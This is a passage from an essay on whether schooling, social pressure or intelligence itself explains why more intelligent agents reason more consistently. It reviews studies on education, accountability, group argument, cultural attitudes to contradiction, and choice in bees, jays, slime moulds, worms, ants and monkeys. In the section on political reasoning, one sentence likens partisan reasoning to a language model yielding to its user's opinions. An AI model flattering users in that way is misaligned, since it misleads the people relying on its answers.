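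(0.54 − 0.5 × 0.4) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.4²)) = 0.34 / 0.79 ≈ 0.43.

Controlling for schooling reduces the variance the two traits share from 29% to 18%. For the link to vanish, schooling's correlations with the two traits would have to multiply to 0.54. If one were 0.5, the other would have to be 1.08, but a correlation can't exceed 1.

Neither this calculation nor any other adjustment to a single survey can distinguish a confound from a route, because both can produce exactly the same three correlations. They differ in what would happen if somebody intervened to raise intelligence. For example, a city might replace its lead pipes, making its children more intelligent. If schooling is a route, some of these children will stay in education longer and become more logical as a result, whereas if it is only a confound, their reasoning will not improve.

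The adjusted figure can also be too low or too high. If able people stay at school longer, comparing people with equal schooling makes them more alike in ability, so the adjustment removes part of the effect of ability. But years of attendance are a rough measure of what someone has learned, so the adjustment can also remove too little of the effect of schooling. If the measure of schooling in the example had a reliability of 0.7, correcting for this would lower the partial correlation from 0.43 to about 0.36.

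### Reasoning without school

Some of the best-known evidence that schools teach logic comes from people with no schooling. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed peasants in Central Asia, many of whom could not read. He told them that all bears are white in the Far North, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. He then asked what colour the bears there are. One man said he didn't know because he had never seen them. Others guessed or relied on their own experience, and only a few used the premises.

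Other researchers have obtained similar results. In *Situated learning and logic*, Kurvers (2017) lists six studies besides Luria's and observes that findings on literacy and thinking in general are mixed, but findings on simple syllogisms are consistent.

Luria's interviews could not show whether reading or schooling made the difference, since people usually learn to read at school. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated the two in Liberia, where the Vai people have their own script and learn it outside school. In 1981 they reported that unschooled people often declined to reason from the premises they were given, even if they could read. People who had attended school were more likely to reason from the premises, which suggests that literacy alone did not make the difference.

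Scribner also examined the reasons people gave for their answers. In one interview, she told a Kpelle farmer from Liberia that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man. The farmer said he could not answer because he had never met Mr Smith, and explained that it is hard to answer questions about a person you don't know. He reasoned in an orderly way from a general rule to a particular case, but he used his own rule instead of the one Scribner had given him.

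Unschooled people might therefore be able to reason from premises but see no reason to accept premises from a stranger. Maria Dias and Paul Harris tested a similar idea with young children in the late 1980s. They gave them premises such as "All cats bark" and "Rex is a cat", and asked whether Rex barks. The children often said no, because cats don't bark. The children reasoned much better when the experimenter presented the problem as make-believe, for example by setting it on another planet.

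The same change helps people who have never been to school. In *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, Dias, Roazzi and colleagues (2005) compared three groups of five-year-olds: middle-class schoolchildren in England and in Brazil, and poor Brazilian children who had never gone to school. The make-believe setting eliminated the differences between children with and without schooling. *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* describes an experiment with illiterate adults who had never attended school and adults with a little schooling. Given only a minimal prompt, both groups relied on their own experience, as Luria's peasants had. When asked to imagine that the premises described a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their conclusions from those premises.

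These results favour the view that unschooled people mostly declined to reason from the premises. Nobody has visited a distant planet, so people asked about one have no personal experience to consult and do not risk vouching for something false. The peasant who would not say that the bears were white did not contradict himself, since he never denied that they were.

School may still teach pupils to treat a question as a self-contained exercise. A pupil who reads that a train leaves at noon at 60 miles an hour learns not to ask whether a real train would do so. Experiments on belief bias require the same habit, and so do many items on intelligence tests. Schooling could therefore raise scores on both without making anyone's beliefs more consistent. But the evidence from make-believe concerns short arguments, so it doesn't show that unschooled people would do as well on harder problems such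 as Wason's cards.

### Whether schooling raises intelligence

For schooling to be a confound, it must raise intelligence test scores as well as improve reasoning. Researchers can't randomly force children to leave school, so they rely on comparisons that come close to an experiment. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 28 such studies, with over 600,000 participants in total. It grouped the studies into three types by design and estimated the effect of one additional year of education for each type.

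| What researchers compared | Gain in IQ points per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same early test score and different amounts of later education | 1.2 | The early test measures ability imperfectly |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in how long the law required them to attend | 2.1 | The result applies mainly to people who would have left early |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | None of the studies tested whether the gain lasts into adulthood |

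A Norwegian reform is an example of the second comparison. From 1955 to 1972, the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but different areas made the change at different times. Young men later took an intelligence test when they entered military service. By comparing areas that had made the change with areas that had not, researchers estimated that each extra year of schooling raised scores by 3.7 points.

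The estimate of 1.2 points may be too high for university education. Suppose two ten-year-olds both score 110, and only one later goes to university. Test scores contain some luck, so the one who went to university was probably already somewhat more able at ten. Comparing their adult scores would then wrongly attribute part of the difference to university. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this problem and for the coarse scoring of the adult test in a British study of people born in 1970, and estimated only 0.4 points a year. Their criticism doesn't affect the comparisons based on reforms and cut-off dates, which don't rely on an early test score.

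Intelligence also affects how long people study. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants to estimate the effects in each direction. Parents pass on their variants at random, so researchers can treat the variants somewhat like the groups in a trial, provided that each variant affects the outcome only through the trait in question. The results suggested that intelligence and schooling raise each other to a similar degree, with each year of schooling adding an estimated 0.16 standard deviations of intelligence, or about 2.4 IQ points. So schooling could confound the link and also be one of the ways intelligence produces it. However, the condition on the variants is hard to meet here, because many variants could affect both intelligence and schooling directly.

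Higher test scores need not mean higher general intelligence (*g*). Most of the studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined used separate tests and did not estimate *g*, so they could not show whether education had raised *g* or only particular skills. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, an earlier study, compared people's scores on a test at age 11 with their scores on a set of tests at age 70, and found that education was linked to particular skills and not to *g*. If schooling improves particular skills, such as solving word problems, without raising *g*, it would explain less of a correlation based on *g*.

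### Whether schooling makes choices more consistent

In *Who is More Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested whether a large group of people made economic choices consistent with maximising a utility function. People with more education or higher incomes were more consistent. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because consistent people stay in education. Two later studies tested whether schooling causes the difference and reached different conclusions.

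Kim and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial in Malawi, which the research network J-PAL summarises in *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*. In 2012 they randomly chose classrooms of girls at 33 secondary schools and offered the pupils a year's tuition and a cash allowance, together worth about $70 per girl, if they stayed in school. Four years later, girls who had been in the 9th or 10th grade completed tasks in which they divided money between options. Some tasks involved risk, and others involved a choice between a payment sooner and a larger payment later.

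The girls who had been offered support in 9th grade scored 3.3 percentage points higher than the comparison group for consistency in the tasks about risk, and 3.1 points higher in those about time. The comparison group scored roughly 83 out of 100, so these were improvements of about 4%. The offer had no effect on girls who had been in 10th grade.

The support reduced dropout among 9th graders by 8.3 percentage points and raised the proportion who passed a national exam by 14.1 points, but it didn't improve the 10th graders' educational outcomes. Consistency therefore improved only in the grade where education improved, which makes schooling a more plausible cause. The money could also have helped in other ways, since $70 was a large sum in a country where annual income per person was about $300. Changes in preferences, cognitive abilities and personality together accounted for only about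 a third of the gain in consistency. This suggests that education can make choices more consistent without an equal rise in intelligence, although short tests may have missed some of the change in ability.

The other study, *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* (Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce, 2019), examined a 1972 reform in England that raised the minimum school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for anyone born after 1 September 1957. The researchers surveyed 2,700 people born within three years of that date and gave them 25 choices about risk with real money at stake. The reform had raised participants' education, qualifications and income, but it had no effect on the quality of their decisions.

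Both results may be right. In Malawi, only about a fifth of women in their early twenties had any secondary education. The English pupils already had about ten years of schooling and gained one more, and they took the test decades later. The reform also kept only about a third of pupils in school longer. If the extra year had made those pupils 3 points more consistent, the average difference between the two groups would have been only 1 point, which a survey of 2,700 people could easily miss. Together, the studies suggest that schooling can improve consistency but that another year does not do so reliably.

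### What mathematics and logic lessons teach

The content of lessons may matter more than their number. In England, pupils can give up mathematics at 16. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) compared 44 pupils who had chosen mathematics with 38 who had chosen English literature without mathematics, testing both groups at the start and end of a year. The test consisted of 32 arguments from rules such as "If there is a T on the card, then there is a 7." The mathematics course did not teach the logic of "if".

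There were four kinds of argument. The percentages in the table are typical results from earlier research, and the last column shows how the mathematics pupils changed over the year.

| Given the rule and that | The conclusion is | Valid? | People who usually accept it | Mathematics pupils after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| there is a T | there is a 7 | Yes | About 100% | Accepted it more |
| there is no 7 | there is no T | Yes | About 60% | Accepted it less |
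| there is a 7 | there is a T | No | About 75% | Accepted it less |
| there is no T | there is no 7 | No | About 55% | Accepted it less |

The literature pupils did not change significantly on any of the four. The mathematics pupils improved on three, but became more likely to reject the valid argument from "no 7" to "no T". They seemed to have learned to treat an "if" statement as relevant only when its first part is true. Attridge and Inglis suggest that this comes from practice at solving equations, in which a pupil starts with an assumption and works forwards. Someone who reasons this way would do badly on Wason's cards, because she would turn over the A but not the 7.

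The mathematics pupils started with higher scores on a version of Raven's matrices, averaging 9.6 out of 18 against 6.9 for the literature pupils. So more able pupils chose a subject that then changed how they reasoned, as the route explanation predicts. Changes in the pupils' scores on Raven's matrices and the CRT did not explain the improvement, which suggests that the lessons did not work by making them more intelligent. But the same year of mathematics might have done less for the pupils who chose literature.

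Teaching logic directly has had disappointing results. In 1986 Patricia Cheng and colleagues reported that 40 hours of training in the logic of "if" did not significantly improve students' performance on four versions of Wason's task. Darrin Lehman and Richard Nisbett followed American undergraduates through four years of university and reported in 1990 that natural science students who took more mathematics courses improved more on such problems. But they measured this improvement with only four problems, and students who were already becoming better reasoners may have chosen to take more mathematics.

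Training in probability and statistics has done better. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones. After a brief session, the participants used statistical reasoning more often and more skillfully. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found large improvements in statistical reasoning among graduate students of psychology and medicine, who regularly have to interpret uncertain evidence, but not among students of chemistry.

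These findings make it unlikely that education produces a general habit of consistency. People seem to learn the particular kinds of reasoning their subjects require. Such learning could still explain part of the correlation between intelligence and rationality, especially since two of the three tests behind Burgoyne and colleagues' estimate concerned probability.

### How much of the link schooling could explain

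A rough calculation combines these effects. Whether schooling is a confound or a route, its contribution to the correlation is approximately

(correlation between intelligence and schooling) × (effect of schooling on reasoning),

with the effect in standard deviations. There is no good estimate of the effect on reasoning in general, so suppose that a year of education improves reasoning as much as it improves intelligence test scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob put that gain at 1.2 points in studies that controlled for earlier scores and 2.1 points in studies of reforms. The standard deviation of schooling in the genetic study was 3.6 years. If the gains add up from year to year, which nobody has established, one standard deviation more schooling would improve reasoning by about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. With the correlation of 0.5 from the invented example, schooling would contribute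 between 0.15 and 0.25 of the observed 0.54.

The larger gain of 5.2 points, from studies of school starting dates, would give schooling a higher share of the link, but those studies tested children and may not apply to adults. The lack of any effect in England and the weak results of logic training suggest a lower share. Schooling therefore probably accounts for less than half of the link.

Studies of people with similar amounts of schooling support this estimate. The pupils in Attridge and Inglis's study had all just finished compulsory education, yet their scores on Raven's matrices correlated at 0.42 with how closely their answers followed standard logic. Stanovich and West's university students had also spent a similar number of years in education, and those with higher SAT scores did better on syllogisms. The length of schooling therefore cannot explain much of these correlations, though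 differences in school quality or choice of subjects may explain some of them.

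## Whether social pressure explains the link in people

If schooling accounts for less than half of the link between intelligence and logical reasoning, social pressure might account for some of the rest. People may learn to be consistent because others punish contradiction. For example, a witness who contradicts herself loses the jury's trust, and a politician who does so gives his opponents an easy way to attack him. Intelligent people may face more of this pressure, because they more often become lawyers or scientists, whose colleagues check what they say. They may also respond to it better, since they are more likely to remember their earlier opinions and notice when a new one conflicts with them.

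This hypothesis predicts that people will reason better when they expect others to examine their reasoning or when someone argues back. It also predicts that people will be less consistent in a culture that tolerates contradiction. But other people don't always reward consistency. If a manager praises a plan on Monday and condemns it on Friday, an employee who agrees with her both times keeps her approval by contradicting himself.

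### Reasoning for an audience

In psychology, "accountability" means the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgements to others. In an experiment that Philip Tetlock published in 1983, participants read the same evidence from a murder trial in different orders and judged whether the defendant was guilty. They gave more weight to whatever they read first, unless they knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. The bias remained among participants who found this out only after reading the evidence.

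Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments of this kind and concluded that accountability can weaken a bias, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. It makes people think more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. They must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what the audience thinks. The audience must also be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for reasons. People who know the audience's view tend to adopt it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said.

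Accountability can even make choices less consistent. Suppose shoppers can't decide between a cheap, basic camera and an expensive, better one. The shop then adds a third camera that costs as much as the expensive one but takes worse pictures. Nobody wants the third camera, but more people now choose the expensive one because it is clearly better than the third. A shopper with a fixed ranking of the first two cameras would make the same choice as before. Itamar Simonson reported in 1989 that this effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. They were looking for a choice that was easy to defend, and they could defend the expensive camera by comparing it with the third.

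People at work also seem to look for what their audience will accept. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy between staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Arguing in groups

Discussion has a much larger and more reliable effect on logical reasoning. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave Wason's card problem to students working alone or in groups of five or six. Only 9% of the students working alone picked the right cards, but 75% of the groups did. Later experiments also found large gains, from 9% to 50% in a 2007 study by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu and from 20% to 63% in a 2016 study by Hugo Mercier and colleagues.

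A group could succeed simply because one member knows the answer and the others copy it. If each person has a 9% chance of solving the problem alone, the chance that a group of five contains at least one solver is

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38%,

and for a group of six it is about 43%. Both figures are well below 75%, so some groups probably worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. The calculation is rough, because Moshman and Geil tested only 32 students individually and just three of them succeeded. But their own interpretation was similar: they attributed the improvement to reasoning together and not to imitation or pressure from other members.

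In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber explain such results by proposing that the function of reasoning is to persuade others with arguments and to evaluate theirs, rather than, as most people assume, to improve an individual's beliefs and decisions. A person trying to persuade has little use for objections to her own view, so the theory predicts that she will mostly look for support. It also predicts that she will be more demanding when someone else is trying to persuade her.

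Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this difference in 2016 by asking participants to solve reasoning problems and write down their arguments. The experimenters later showed participants one of their own arguments as if it came from another participant who had given a different answer. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument. They were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer, so they could tell good arguments from bad ones but had applied a lower standard to their own.

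Critics accept much of this evidence but doubt that persuasion is still the main use of reasoning. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but contends that people then came to use it for reflection and for decisions with serious consequences. An engineer who checks a bridge design alone, for instance, has nobody to persuade. Discussion also works best on problems such as Wason's cards, where one member can show the others why an answer is right. When like-minded people discuss a political question, their opinions often become more extreme.

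These experiments support only part of the hypothesis. Other people help a reasoner by noticing her mistakes, and she may correct a mistake out of curiosity even if nobody would think less of her for making it. This fits the earlier finding that intelligence helps people more with resolving an inconsistency they have been shown than with finding one themselves.

### Cultures that tolerate contradiction

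The best-known evidence that demands for consistency differ between cultures is Peng and Nisbett's *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction*. They argued that Americans typically treat a contradiction as a sign that one side is wrong, while Chinese people look for a middle way in which both sides contain some truth. They called the second approach dialectical thinking.

In one of their five studies, 34 American and 32 Chinese graduate students wrote about a conflict of values between mothers and daughters. Among the Chinese students, 72% addressed both sides and sought a compromise, compared with 26% of the Americans. Another study gave the same students two arguments for each of two conclusions. One conclusion was that Aristotle was wrong to think that heavier objects fall faster. The logical argument, which was Galileo's, starts from Aristotle's assumption. If a heavy object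 rests on a light one, the pair should fall faster than the heavy object alone because together they weigh more, but also more slowly because the light object acts as a brake. This is a contradiction, so the assumption must be false. The other argument was that Aristotle had ignored surrounding factors such as wind. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant always preferring the second kind of argument, the Chinese students averaged 2.22 and the Americans 1.56.

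Neither result shows that the Chinese students held contradictory beliefs. Blaming both a mother and her daughter for a quarrel is not contradictory, and someone who finds Galileo's argument less appealing still agrees with his conclusion.

Peng and Nisbett came closer to testing consistency. They asked 102 students in Michigan and 136 in Beijing to rate how strongly they believed summaries of research findings. The findings came in pairs, such as one linking smoking to being thin and another suggesting otherwise. Some students read only one finding from each pair, and others read both. American students who read both believed the more plausible finding *more* than those who had read it alone. Chinese students who read both believed the more plausible finding less and the less plausible one more. Peng and Nisbett point out that both groups made a mistake. Evidence against a claim should not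 strengthen belief in it, and reading a more plausible opposing claim should not make an implausible one more credible. The paired findings only seemed to conflict, so believing both was not illogical.

Attempts to repeat these results have often failed. In *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2015) re-examined two of the experiments, added a new one, and found that Chinese and French participants behaved similarly. Mercier, whose theory predicts that people everywhere respond to disagreement in much the same way, was part of this team. Van der Henst, in *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, found that Japanese and French participants both favoured their own view when contradicted. Other researchers repeated a comparison of proverbs from the original paper and found no difference in how much Chinese and American participants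 liked paradoxical ones such as "Too humble is half proud". *Investigating cross-cultural differences in reasoning, vision, and social cognition through replication* reports a broader attempt with American and Chinese students that found few of the expected differences.

Other researchers see strong support for the cultural difference. *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010) reviewed a decade of work and concluded that many studies had replicated and extended Peng and Nisbett's core finding. *The Dialectical Self Around the World* (2026) combined 139 studies with 23,629 participants in 28 countries. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong had the highest average scores for dialectical thinking. *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* (Setionago, 2026) reports that the scores were only weakly related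 to education and unrelated to collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual. Most participants were urban university students, and many countries contributed only one or a few studies.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because the 2026 analysis used a questionnaire about how people see themselves. A woman who describes herself as both shy and outgoing may be shy at work and outgoing at home, so her answers would be consistent. People in East Asia do seem to describe themselves in more contradictory terms, but there is much weaker evidence that they more readily accept contradictory claims about the world. Argument also improves reasoning there, since Mercier and colleagues found in 2016 that Japanese participants solved a standard logic problem much more often in groups than alone.

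### Discomfort at one's own inconsistency

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs, wishes or actions conflict. In a common experiment, participants rate several music albums, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. Many rate the chosen album higher and the rejected one lower the second time, which makes the choice look more justified. If this discomfort comes from learned social demands, it should vary with those demands.

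In *Culture, Dissonance, and Self-Affirmation*, Heine and Lehman ran a version of this experiment with Canadian and Japanese students, some of whom first received positive or negative feedback about themselves. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the Canadians' ratings of the two albums moved furthest apart after negative feedback, while the Japanese students' ratings did not move apart significantly under any condition.

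Later experiments showed that Japanese participants do justify their choices in some settings. In *Is There Any “Free” Choice?*, Shinobu Kitayama and colleagues reminded some participants of other people, either with a questionnaire or by leaving a picture of simple drawn faces in view. Japanese participants changed their ratings only with such a reminder, while European Americans changed theirs without one. The social pressure hypothesis predicts the Japanese result. But Toshie Imada and Kitayama reported in 2010 that the same kind of picture reduced the effect among European Americans, perhaps because a choice made under observation felt less like their own.

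In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen also described a statistical flaw in these experiments. Ratings are imprecise, so someone who gives two albums the same score may slightly prefer one. She will probably choose that album and give it a higher score when she rates them again, even if her opinion never changed. This could produce much of the average effect, but it doesn't easily explain why a picture of faces changed the effect in opposite directions in two cultures.

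People also differ in how much they want to be consistent. In 1995, Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published a questionnaire that measures how much people want to be consistent, to appear consistent to others, and for other people to be consistent. Only participants with high scores showed the usual dissonance effects. Cialdini and colleagues later asked students in Poland and the United States whether they would take part in a survey. Thinking about their own past behaviour influenced the Americans more than the Poles, while thinking about what their peers had done influenced the Poles more.

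If social pressure made intelligent people more consistent, we might expect them to score higher on the part of the questionnaire about appearing consistent, but no established finding shows that they do. Even a strong wish to be consistent would not guarantee logical beliefs, because a person can satisfy it by refusing to change her mind.

### Pressure to agree with one's own side

Dan Kahan and colleagues tested what happens when the correct answer to a problem may be unwelcome to a person's political allies. They gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, and then a table of results. In one version the table described a trial of a skin cream:

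| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream, or about 75%, and in 107 of the 128 who did not, or about 84%, so patients who used the cream did worse. Many people wrongly conclude that the cream works because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. Kahan and colleagues also swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the right answer.

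More numerate participants interpreted the skin cream table correctly more often. In the gun version, people in both political camps did better when the right answer supported their side. The difference was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the more numerate. Kahan argues that a voter's opinion about guns has almost no effect on gun laws, but she could lose friends by disagreeing with them. It can therefore serve her interests to use her ability to defend the group's position. Like a language model that yields to its user's opinions, she is responding to pressure to agree, which can conflict with logic.

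The finding that numeracy makes this bias worse has not replicated consistently. When Thérèse Lind and colleagues gave 1,015 Swedish adults a similar problem about refugees and crime, participants again did 18 to 20 percentage points better when the answer suited their outlook, but the more numerate were less biased. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found in 2023 no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. Matthew Nurse and Will Grant did find Kahan's pattern in Australia, using a problem about climate change. The bias itself appears fairly reliably, but the effect of ability on it varies from study to study. This resembles the evidence that myside bias has little to do with intelligence.

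### Whether pressure explains the correlation itself

No study appears to have tested whether social pressure explains the correlation between intelligence and consistency. The experiments on accountability and group discussion compare people who have to answer to others or talk with them against people who don't. Pressure that improved everyone's reasoning equally would raise average consistency but leave the correlation unchanged. Pressure could explain the correlation only if it affected intelligent people more or reached them more often.

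As in the calculation about schooling, the contribution of pressure is approximately the correlation between intelligence and exposure to pressure, multiplied by the effect of that pressure on consistency. If both were 0.3, pressure would account for only about 0.09 of the 0.54 correlation that Burgoyne and colleagues observed. For pressure to explain the whole correlation, both would have to be about 0.73. Nobody has measured either, but the mixed results on accountability make so strong an effect unlikely.

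Researchers could test this idea directly by measuring people's intelligence, then randomly assigning them to solve reasoning problems anonymously or for an expert audience whose views they don't know. If the link exists mainly because intelligent people respond better to pressure, it should be weaker among those who answer anonymously. The studies that established the link already provide some evidence against this version of the hypothesis, because their participants generally didn't have to defend their answers to anyone. Those participants may, however, have been following habits they learned from earlier criticism. To test that, researchers would need to follow children for years and record how often other people challenged them.

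The theories differ on how consistent an intelligent agent would be if it never had to justify itself. If social pressure produces the whole link, such an agent would be no more consistent than a less intelligent one. On Mercier and Sperber's account, it would mostly find support for its first idea, because nobody would argue back. If the argument from exploitation is right, it would still remove inconsistencies that harmed it. For example, a hermit who plans to eat all her grain over the winter and to sow half of it in spring will have nothing to sow unless she notices the conflict, whether or not anyone criticises her. But she could hold contradictory opinions about the origin of the stars all her life without any effect on her food supply.

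## Consistent choice in animals and organisms without brains

Neither schooling nor social pressure to defend opinions can explain how consistently bees choose. If intelligence makes agents consistent wherever it occurs, one might expect monkeys to choose more consistently than bees, and bees more consistently than organisms without brains. Biologists have tested many species by offering them a choice of food, drink or nest sites, whereas the raters in Sohl-Dickstein's survey could only give their impressions of how coherent animals are.

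### Testing choice without language

These experiments measure the coherence of an animal's preferences, because it cannot state its beliefs. The simplest test is for transitivity. If a jay prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. Animals seldom pick the same option every time, so biologists count choices and usually say an animal prefers the option it picks more than half the time.

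A second test adds a poor third option, called a decoy, like the bad camera that made shoppers choose the expensive one. Suppose a jay picks A on 60% of its visits and B on 40%. The experimenter then adds C, which the jay picks on 10% of visits. If C takes visits from A and B in proportion, the jay will pick A on 54% and B on 36%. If C resembles B, it might take a larger share of its visits from B. It would be much stranger if B's share rose to 45%, because adding an option the jay could have ignored would have made it pick B more often. This would break a rule that economists call regularity.

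### Bees and birds

In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), the biologist Sharoni Shafir gave 15 honeybees pairs of artificial flowers that varied in depth and in the amount of sugar water they held. Three bees chose in a cycle, preferring flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. The other twelve made choices that fit a fixed ranking but also fit Shafir's alternative explanation, that bees compare two flowers one feature at a time and never give either an overall value.

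An experiment with twelve wild gray jays in a Canadian park shows how such comparisons could make choices intransitive. Each jay could hop into one of two wire tubes to collect raisins, and going further in presumably felt more dangerous. One raisin lay 28 cm inside, two raisins 42 cm and three raisins 56 cm. Over 50 visits for each pair, every jay preferred one raisin to two, and two raisins to three. A jay with a fixed ranking would prefer one raisin to three, but none clearly did. On average, they picked the single raisin on 48% of visits. The jays may have followed a simple rule of taking the safer option unless the other offered much more food.

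Both species also failed the decoy test. Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, added a relatively unattractive third option to a choice between two. The bees' and jays' preferences both shifted towards whichever original option was more similar to the new one, and the jays' preferences shifted enough to violate regularity. Seven hummingbirds also violated regularity in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (2002).

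Cycles in averaged choices are weaker evidence of incoherent preferences than they seem. A bee's ranking of three flowers might change with its hunger, so that it ranks them A, B, C on a third of its visits, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. It would then pick A over B on two thirds of visits, B over C on two thirds, and C over A on two thirds, even though its preferences are coherent at any one moment.

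### Slime mould and worms

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* spends most of its life as a plasmodium, a spreading mat that is a single giant cell with no neurons. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the organism, describes it as making decisions in the minimal sense that it selects one of several options based on features it can perceive.

Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, used slime moulds to test whether comparing options is a by-product of having a brain. Light damages slime moulds, so Latty and Beekman offered them a choice between a patch of 3% oatmeal in the dark and a patch of 5% oatmeal under bright light. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the slime moulds chose each patch about equally often. When the researchers added a patch of 1% oatmeal in the dark,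 few slime moulds chose it, but about 80% now chose the 3% patch and about 20% the 5% patch. When the options came in pairs, however, the slime moulds' choices were transitive.

These percentages describe groups of plasmodia, so they don't show that any individual contradicted itself. Between-subjects experiments on framing have the same limitation.

The slime mould is otherwise good at finding food. *Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015) describes how it finds the shortest path through a maze and enters the light only if the food there is at least five times as concentrated as the food in the dark. In another experiment, researchers placed it between two areas with different amounts of food, so that it had to divide its effort between exploring and feeding. Its behaviour best fit a rule of exploring each area in proportion to the food it had already found there. This rule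 is far simpler than the best possible strategy but works nearly as well.

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its choices can form a cycle. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred the odour of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out that the cycle came from combining worms with different rankings. They had searched for odours and doses that would produce such a cycle, so the result doesn't show that worms usually choose this way. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* reports that worms passed the decoy test in most cases but failed it when the options affected an asymmetric circuit of sensory neurons.

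### Ant colonies and their members

*Temnothorax* ants live in small cavities such as hollow acorns, and a colony that loses its home must agree on a new one. In *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, Edwards and Pratt (2009) offered colonies two nest sites, each better than the other in some respect. Adding a third, less attractive site did not change the colonies' preference between the first two.

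In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (2011), Sasaki and Pratt then compared colonies with single ants. These ants like dark nests with small entrances, so Sasaki and Pratt offered them a choice between a darker site and one with a smaller entrance. A decoy changed the preferences of ants choosing alone but not those of whole colonies. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) reports from earlier experiments that single ants also choose worse when they have many sites to consider, but colonies don't.

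A colony may avoid the error because most of its members never compare sites, and a decoy can't make a site look better to an ant that has never seen the decoy. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model in which an ant that finds a poor site keeps searching, and an ant that finds an acceptable one recruits nestmates to it. Better sites gain recruits faster, so the colony tends to end up in the best one even if each ant knows only one site.

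Colonies don't always choose better than their members, though. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues found that colonies did better than single ants when two nests were similar, but worse when the difference was obvious (*Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, 2013).

*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) offers one explanation for why ant colonies pass the decoy test and slime moulds fail it. In its mathematical model, the more support an option has, the more it attracts. If this feedback is strong, an early lead can decide the outcome. The best strength of feedback also depends on the number of options, so a process that chooses well between two may choose badly among three. Feedback is strong in slime mould, because a tube that carries more fluid towards food grows thicker and then carries even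 more. It is weaker in ants at first, when scouts lead nestmates to a site one at a time.

If Nicolis and colleagues are right, a decoy could change the slime mould's choice without any part of it comparing the options, contrary to Latty and Beekman's interpretation. The ants also show that a group can be more consistent than its members because of how it combines their decisions, without any member becoming more intelligent.

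### Monkeys and prices

Economists' tests of revealed preference work with monkeys as well as people. In 2017 Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Charles Plott and Wolfram Schultz reported an experiment in which rhesus monkeys repeatedly chose between bundles of two drinks. A monkey might, for example, be indifferent between a bundle with plenty of blackcurrant juice and a little water and one with less juice and more water. From many such pairs, the researchers drew indifference curves, which connect bundles that a monkey likes equally. The curves didn't cross, the monkeys' choices were transitive, and adding a third bundle didn't change their preferences between the original two. The monkeys behaved as if they were maximising a utility function, though with some randomness.

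*Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, 2021) found that monkeys also satisfied continuity, one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The rewards were ordinary drinks, so the experiment didn't test the hard cases for continuity, which involve outcomes as bad as torture.

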